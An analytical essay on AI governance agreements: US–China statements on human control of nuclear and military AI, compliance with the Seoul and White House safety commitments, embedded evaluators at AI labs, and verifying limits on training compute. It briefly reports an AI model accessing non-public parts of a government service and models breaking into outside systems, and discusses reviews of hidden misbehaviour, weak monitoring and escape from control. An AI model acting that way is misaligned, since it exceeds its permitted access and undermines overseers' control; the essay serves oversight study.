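Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument that wider membership weakens an agreement with eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the tightest pollution limit to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven join and vote on one limit, the sixth country's preference wins because it is in the middle. If only the five strictest join, the third country's preference wins and the limit is tighter.

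Gilligan replies that this result depends on every member accepting the same limit. In his example, four countries each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. The table gives his results when one of the four drafts the treaty and each country can have its own limit.

| | All five join | The fifth stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Country drafting the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
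| Each of the next three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Admitting the reluctant fifth country lowers the total by 37%, and three of the others also cut more. Any reduction it makes benefits the rest, so the drafter can ask more of them in return. However, the fifth country would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, though he acknowledges that real treaties rarely work that way. Trade restrictions like those in the chemical ban address the problem more practically, by making it expensive to stay out.

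The argument so far is about how much states give up, which is different from how closely others inspect them. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) object, for a similar reason, to treating depth as a single quantity. The Additional Protocol, for example, tightened inspection without changing what the NPT forbids.

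Inspections can also differ between members that follow the same rules. The IAEA estimates how long each state would need to obtain material for a bomb by every plausible route, such as misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. It then puts more effort into routes that take less than two years than into those that take more than five. A separate agreement for each state could be tailored even more closely, but Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that separate agreements take more work to negotiate. The IAEA mostly avoids that work by using standard texts and adjusting how it applies them.

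### What this means when a few states hold most of the compute

An AI agreement could scale inspection in a similar way. Countries with large clusters of AI chips would admit inspectors, while a country with few chips would only report its imports and its largest data centres. This exemption should end automatically once a country's stock of chips passes a set level. The IAEA's old small quantities protocols have remained in force for two decades after its board called them a weakness, because each state had to agree to give up its own.

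The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so a limit on large training runs would achieve little without both of them. Excluding the more reluctant one, as Downs and colleagues might suggest, would produce a stricter agreement that left out a country it needed to cover. How intrusive the inspections can be therefore depends mainly on what Washington and Beijing will each accept. Needing only two countries makes the negotiation simpler, but the agreement can't go ahead without one that refuses. The NPT is a weak precedent because its heaviest inspections fall on states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection.

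Gilligan's unequal limits would also be harder to accept in AI than in pollution, because military rivals care about who has more, while the countries he describes care about total pollution. A treaty that let the United States keep a larger share of compute because it started with more would resemble the naval ratio that Japan resented and eventually rejected.

Access to advanced chips could persuade many other countries to join, much as access to chemicals did. It would work best on countries that import all their chips and want more of them. China makes some of its own and already faces American export controls, so the threat of exclusion would affect it less. The United States could offer to relax those controls in return for inspections, but China would then have more compute to use if it later expelled the inspectors.

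## The US–China statements on human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

The United States and China have a few AI agreements, none of which provides for inspectors, declarations or any other way to verify compliance. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the United States, the presidents agreed two months later that humans should take part in major military decisions.

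### China's refusals and the Lima statement

The United States first made the nuclear promise on its own in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. It included similar language in a draft international declaration on military AI in February 2023, but had removed it by November because some governments would not endorse it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* notes that China was not the only government to hesitate.

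President Biden's aides hoped that Xi Jinping would agree to something similar when the two leaders met in California that November. Xi did not, and the two governments did not start formal talks on the subject. Lawfare suggests several reasons. The two governments had barely discussed military AI before. The United States had already bound itself, so it had nothing new to offer in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it, a bias called reactive devaluation.

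American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. That September, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, China had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control but had avoided direct statements about its own nuclear forces.

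Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI. Both governments published the commitment. American officials said that neither country had been about to let a machine make the decision, and described the statement as a foundation for addressing longer-term risks.

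The Lima wording is narrower than the wording China had refused.

| Statement | Form | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | One government's policy | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Non-binding text; China did not sign | The same |
| Lima, November 2024 | Leaders' statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
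| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Understanding described by a US official | Major military operations, or perhaps any military decision |

Before a president can decide how to respond to an attack, satellites and radars have to detect it, software has to combine their signals, and officers have to interpret them and propose a response. The Seoul text covers these steps, but the Lima statement doesn't mention them. A leader who approved a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would therefore arguably have complied with the Lima statement. This may be why China could accept it, though China may just have preferred a bilateral deal to a text that others had drafted.

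### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them. Both are economic officials with no authority over nuclear forces.

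Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word except in their name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, and added that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but China kept "AI" in its text.

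The difference is probably cosmetic, but there are others like it. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two accounts of the May summit and finds that both governments welcomed "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. An incident channel needs more precise terms, because officials have to decide whether a particular event calls for a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what type of incident would call for a warning or what the warning would contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving a warning.

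In June 2026, during an internal exercise at the American AI company OpenAI, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether a model had malfunctioned or the United States had attacked them. Nobody can tell from the published terms whether Washington would have had to call Beijing.

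A government that had attacked on purpose might also use the channel to call the attack an accident. The other side would have no reason to believe the message unless it could check details in the message against its own computer logs. The channel is therefore a confidence-building measure. It could still be valuable, because a government whose software has malfunctioned badly usually wants its rival to know that it was an accident.

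The governments had planned another round of the dialogue for November. In a speech in New York that month, Bessent said the United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings and set up a way for either side to promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes adds that he expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject. A China Daily editorial of 12 November supported dialogue but complained that the United States was calling for cooperation while restricting China's access to technology.

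It is unclear whether this round took place. As of 17 November neither government had announced a date, and by early December there was no public sign of a separate meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, had reported that the American side planned to raise the subject. Both governments may count that discussion as the promised exchange.

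### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The clearest account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from a television interview Bessent gave on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

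These would be very different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out a thousand drones that choose their own targets. The general has kept the last promise, because a human launched the operation. But if every choice of target is a military decision, each drone's choice violates the first promise. Bessent may have been speaking loosely on television, but without a published text, his words are the best guide to what the Americans think they agreed to.

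China has described its position more generally. Sputnik's Chinese service reports that Xi called for humans to keep control of AI when he was in Washington in September. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the call in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Neither position rules out the understanding that Bessent described, because a government can oppose international rules for AI companies and still want a person to order its air strikes.

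Neither government seems to have published a text or procedure to go with the understanding. According to the headline of a 28 November article by Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how it would work. Trump and Xi could explain it in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why nobody outside could see a breach

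The United States can count Chinese missile silos by satellite, but it can't see what software Chinese officers use to decide whether a missile attack is real. That software runs on closed military networks, and an update could change what it does overnight without any change visible by satellite.

Outsiders have missed large changes in nuclear command before. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system meant to launch its missiles even if an American strike had killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and communications with the leadership failed, a few officers in a protected bunker could order the launch. The Western public learned of it only in the early 1990s, even though Soviet nuclear forces had been a top priority for American intelligence.

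Inspectors could not solve the problem. To confirm that humans control a nuclear decision, they would need to read the software, study the command procedures and watch an exercise. They would then know how to disrupt or deceive the system, which is among the most dangerous things a nuclear power could reveal to a rival. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the agreement is almost completely closed.

Even if a government opened everything to inspection, it might remain unclear whether humans were in control, because a person can be present without contributing much to the decision. An officer who has to approve a hundred targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each. If the software is nearly always right and the officer has to justify overruling it to a superior, approval becomes a habit.

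Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, provides an example of more substantial human involvement. In September 1983, a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. He had his own reason to doubt the system, and enough time and authority to act on it. If he had been given only a single AI-generated estimate that an attack was 98% likely, a human would still have been "involved", but he would have had much less information on which to base his decision.

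A government that discovered a breach would have no good way to punish it. Many older limits held because countries feared retaliation in kind. But if China automated its nuclear launch decisions, the United States could retaliate in kind only by automating its own, which would put Americans in more danger too.

### What a cheap promise can tell a rival

Economists and political scientists study promises like these with signalling theory, which describes when one party can learn another's intentions from what it says or does. A message is evidence of good intentions only if a party with bad intentions would be less likely to send it. Both kinds of party may send what researchers call cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bring no penalty for lying.

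Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70% chance that China intends to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and a 30% chance that China would automate them if that offered an advantage. A China with good intentions would certainly sign a statement. Once China signs, Washington should put the chance of good intentions at

P = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)s]

where:

- p is the chance it assigned before the signature, here 0.7;
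- s is the chance that a China with bad intentions would sign too.

If that China would certainly sign, s = 1 and P stays at 70%, so Washington has learned nothing. If it would sign half the time, P rises to about 82%, and if it would never sign, P rises to 100%.

A government that plans to cheat will decline to sign only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains by signing. If it would gain goodwill worth 1 by signing and lose 10 if exposed as a liar, the chance of exposure has to be above 10% to deter it. Outsiders can see almost nothing in this case, so even a very large penalty deters very little.

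The political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can accept a burden in advance, for instance by moving troops, or it can arrange to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word. Neither country accepted any burden in advance for the statements of 2024 and 2026. A later penalty would have to come mostly from inside the government, since the officers and engineers who build a command system know what it does even if foreigners don't. An American official who objected to a breach could go to Congress or a newspaper, but a Chinese official who did so would take a much greater risk. The same words therefore commit the United States more firmly than they commit China, which is the asymmetry that worries Dodge and Hochberg.

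But the United States had already made its nuclear promise in 2022, so its signature in Lima revealed little new. China's signature may have revealed more. If the promise had been worthless to everyone, China would have had little reason to refuse it in 2023 and again in Seoul. Its reluctance suggests that it saw a downside to agreeing, perhaps losing freedom to automate or perhaps only appearing to give in. If Lawfare is right about reactive devaluation, China was mostly concerned about appearing to give in, and its refusals reveal little about its plans.

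### Shared interest and domestic rules

A statement that is neither binding nor verified can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A driver who tells an oncoming driver which side of a narrow road they will take has no reason to lie, because both want to avoid a crash. Nuclear launch is partly similar, because no leader wants a software error to start a nuclear war. Leaders who guard their power closely also have another reason to keep the decision to themselves. The designers of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliatory launch system, considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service left the final decision to officers in a bunker, although no agreement required this.

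If both governments want human control anyway, the statement changes less, much as the matching nuclear withdrawals of 1991 mostly gave each side something it already wanted. It may still ease each government's worst fears about the other, which matters because planners who believe a rival is automating will argue for doing the same. Since Lima, an American or Chinese officer who opposes such a plan can also cite the president's own words. A general who favours automation could still dismiss the other side's promise as a trick, as General Smirnov probably did with Nixon's announcement on germ weapons.

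Governments can also turn the promise into domestic rules. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence law stating as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Lima statement probably didn't cause this, because members of Congress had been proposing similar language since 2023. But a law reaches the people who write software specifications, and it is harder to drop than a sentence in a summit statement.

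The promise also seems to have survived a change of US president. Shortly after the Lima meeting, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) said that Trump might keep to it or withhold it as a bargaining chip. Two years later, his administration presented a broader version as one of the main achievements of his trip to Asia.

The case for shared interest is much weaker for ordinary military operations. The Center for AI Policy argues that armed forces have no incentive to give up autonomous weapons, because faster responses can win battles and these weapons don't carry the same consequences as nuclear ones. The Shenzhen understanding therefore goes further than the Lima statement in the area where both countries have the most reason to automate. They will be strongly tempted to cheat if they take the broad version seriously, but will hardly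 have to change anything if they adopt the narrow version, which only requires a human to launch the operation.

### Vagueness and false reassurance

Some vagueness was probably necessary for agreement. Defining "control" would have forced each side to discuss how its command system works, and the Center for AI Policy expected even friendly negotiators to struggle to define autonomy. But when the words fit almost any conduct, a government can't accuse its rival of a breach or prove that it has complied itself. Each side can also sincerely believe that the other has broken a promise, when the other never thought it had made that promise.

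The greater danger is that officials come to treat the statement as evidence that China is complying. Officials who had announced a success, as Kerry and Rice had done over Syria's declaration, might be reluctant to hear from an intelligence analyst who saw signs of automation in China's nuclear forces. So far, the United States does not seem to have become less wary. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. In the interview in which he described the agreement, Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

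The United States also has not given up anything military that it wanted to keep. If China breaks the nuclear promise, Americans will face a greater risk of accidental war, but they would have faced the same risk without the statement. The statement would leave them worse off only if the United States had relied on it, for example by spending less on understanding Chinese command systems or on making its own forces able to survive a mistaken launch.

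### Conduct that would show the statements mattered

Years without an AI-launched nuclear war will be poor evidence that the statements worked, because almost everyone expected no such war anyway. Better evidence would be a government doing something it probably wouldn't do if it didn't care about keeping its promise.

China could put the Lima commitment into a published military doctrine, or sign the broader Seoul wording it refused. Either step would make the promise harder for the Chinese government to disown and make its officers more likely to hear of it. The United States could keep the 2022 language in its next nuclear policy review. Dropping it would be a bad sign, since the United States has been making that promise the longest.

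Both governments could also agree on what "involved" means. Even an unverifiable definition would help if it specified, for example, that an officer must have information from a source other than the AI system and be free to refuse its recommendation. Each country's own auditors could then test its systems against the definition. If either military delayed or redesigned a weapon because of the promise, that would be the best evidence that the promise was useful, though outsiders might never hear of it.

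The incident channel will be easier to judge because officials run both ends of it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the two countries can sustain this kind of contact when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from it. But Chinese officials have often cut contact when relations were bad. In August 2022 China cancelled military talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

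A routine test of the line would therefore prove little. It would mean more if one government used the line to admit an embarrassing failure of its own AI, and the other answered during a dispute over Taiwan or chips and held off retaliating while it checked the story. Admitting such a failure gives a rival something to exploit, so the message would be more credible than one that carried no risk for the sender.

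## The Seoul AI safety commitments: promises checked mainly by outsiders

Some AI companies' promises are easier to assess than the statements by Trump and Xi, because the companies promised to publish documents that anyone could read. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Outsiders have since compared the companies' actions with their promises, and have done the same for an earlier set of promises to the White House.

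### What the companies promised

The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists companies outside the United States, such as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

Each company agreed to test its models for severe risks, secure their weights and publish a safety framework. As Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains, the framework had to set out when a risk would become "intolerable" and how the company would keep it below that point. A company that couldn't do this would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

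No government or international body had the job of checking compliance, and the text contained no penalties. Each company also chose its own thresholds and could change them later. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards shared thresholds, but China did not join them.

The companies had a poor record on an earlier promise. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute access to models before release.

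### Who published a framework

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the other eight.

| Status by late 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
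| Published after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have mattered. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month. Without the summit, some might have written a framework eventually, but it is hard to explain why so many would have finished in the same month.

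Many of the frameworks were incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), an American campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the commitment. xAI promised in its draft to publish a final version within three months, but did not publish one until August.

None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) had published a framework, while nine of the eleven American ones had. This fits Dodge and Hochberg's prediction of uneven compliance. But a French company and an Emirati one had not published one either, and three companies are too few to say much about China, whose government had promised nothing.

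### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgments, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

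The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Their second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public safety information with the government.

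The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but it is misleading because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks.

A low score shows that a company published too little evidence, not that it broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details secret. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that every security measure had been documented by at least one company without revealing much.

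The scores can also be too generous. One commitment was to protect children, but it didn't specify how. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its services makes some abuse impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps because the commitment set no stricter standard. A more exact promise would have made both the scoring and the compliance easier to judge.

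### Companies rewrite their frameworks

Several companies that published a framework later loosened it. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first acknowledge the change publicly. The Seoul commitments make no exception for competitors' actions.

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security than any of its previous models, but about a week earlier it had narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally.

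Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints an exchange about this change between Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed it among signs that the company was abandoning its principles. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and named other decisions that had cost it money for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

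Other changes went the opposite way. In September 2025 Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. A year later, after several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Neither Anthropic's framework nor any outside body forced it to slow down. The companies seem to have responded more to visible failures than to what they had signed in Seoul.

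Inspectors would not have prevented companies from loosening their policies, because the companies announced the changes. This is closer to Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties than to the secret Soviet germ programme, although Japan had to give two years' notice and a company can change its framework the day it needs to. Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow the policies they still have, because until recently outsiders could rarely look inside the companies.

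### Evaluators inside the companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September Amodei proposed that every leading company go further and give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

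Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

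On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
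| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them | OpenAI can request them |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | What staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

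The last limit in the table matters most for catastrophic risk, because a company usually runs its most capable models internally before it sells them. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn only about released models.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to its staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

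Both Apollo and Transluce can report publicly when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights make it harder for a company to pass off a partial review as a complete one. But a reader who knows that a passage is missing can't tell whether it described a danger or a trade secret. American officials faced a similar problem when Iraq obstructed inspectors, and they wrongly concluded that it was hiding banned weapons.

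### What METR could conclude

METR's review of 20 October shows how uncertain a favourable judgment can be. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers did not yet have employee-like access and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

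They tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out hidden misbehaviour, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a rise in the risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

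The reviewers' verdict was therefore reassuring about July's models but is little evidence about later ones. It is like finding that a country has not built a bomb because it lacks uranium, while it buys more every month.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had seen a great deal of internal data, but much of the evidence still had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure what it meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

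The public could not check this reasoning, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers advance faster. This is a commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off, and withholding the details may benefit safety if it slows a race.

Cotra argues that people are too quick to talk about "verifying" safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Unlike inspectors counting warheads, who know what they are looking for, METR's staff have to judge what counts as evidence as well as collect it, which makes verification harder for them than monitoring. Narrower promises, such as reporting every serious incident within a set time, would be easier for embedded evaluators to check.

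Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, that it shares a building with some of their employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Despite these ties, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support an earlier risk estimate, and that the company had miscounted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic's power to withdraw access is a more serious weakness. Expelling critics would embarrass the company, but it could still do so, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisors.

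### Did the promises change anything?

The Seoul commitments probably made companies publish frameworks they would otherwise have published later or not at all. The commitments did much less to make companies accept a burdensome limit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that had written frameworks before the summit, later gave themselves more freedom to respond to competitors.

We can't tell from the White House scores how much the promises changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, but those six may have been doing more on safety anyway. This selection problem arises in judging any agreement. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for instance, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

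The frameworks did make it easier for legislators to require them by law, at least in California, because several companies had already shown that they could write them. The state's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they are complying. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law and wanted a stronger one. The Seoul summit did not lead to Europe's AI Act, since European governments gave the act final approval on the day the companies signed.

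### How far this applies to states

States can't count on that last step. California could make its companies' promises binding, but no legislature can bind the United States and China. Companies also face pressure from staff who can resign and talk to reporters, and from customers who can leave. Such pressure is weaker on a defence ministry, and weakest on one in an authoritarian state.

The evidence about deadlines applies better to governments. A government that has promised to publish a military AI policy by a certain date will find it awkward to miss the date, because everyone can see whether the document exists. The evidence about rewriting probably applies too, since governments face at least as much pressure from rivals as companies do. An agreement that lets each side set its own threshold should therefore at least require each side to give notice before changing it.

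The embedded evaluators are a less useful precedent. Anthropic can show METR its secrets because METR does not build competing models, and it can keep those secrets out of the published report. If the United States inspected a Chinese laboratory, the inspectors would work for the laboratory's rival. A neutral body could take METR's place, but after UNSCOM both governments would have reason to suspect it of spying.

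## A limit on AI training: what could be checked and what could not

A government can see much more of a rival's AI training than of its nuclear launch software. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. The United States, China and the European Union already require some developers to report on their own systems. But such reports don't replace outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

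### Daley's reference case

Daley uses a demanding test case to work out what outside checks would involve. In this case, the United States and China agree that any training run using more than a set amount of computation on listed types of chips is illegal unless the country declares it in advance and lets monitors follow it. Neither country has to slow its research, but each gets warning of what the other is about to train.

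National laws would make laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators keep records that show any tampering. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip counts, and could ask for limited access to a site when the two didn't match. Other countries with large data centres would have to cooperate too, because either side could otherwise train its models there.

Daley assumes that both governments expect the AI race to continue and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its own small lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival.

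*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to break such an agreement. A country could describe a declared run falsely, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It could also do undeclared work in a known data centre, or use a hidden one. A careful cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. If, for illustration, monitors would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, they have about a 30% chance of catching that cheater.

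Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that copy the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They think a full version of any one layer could cover all four kinds of violation. But they expect a determined government could get around the first three layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

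### Finding data centres and counting chips

Satellites can already find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022. A site of that size needs much larger cooling equipment than other buildings with the same floor area. The estimate rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

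Satellite monitoring needs no permission and reveals only what a rival can already see. But Scher and Thiergart warn that images are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI or something else. Inspectors could find out by going inside, and the number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325.

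Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says this could start almost immediately if governments agreed. The inspected country would reveal how much computing power it has and how it connects its chips. Daley adds that a rival could work out how fast the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. Baker and colleagues consider the location of data centres less sensitive than the models inside them, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

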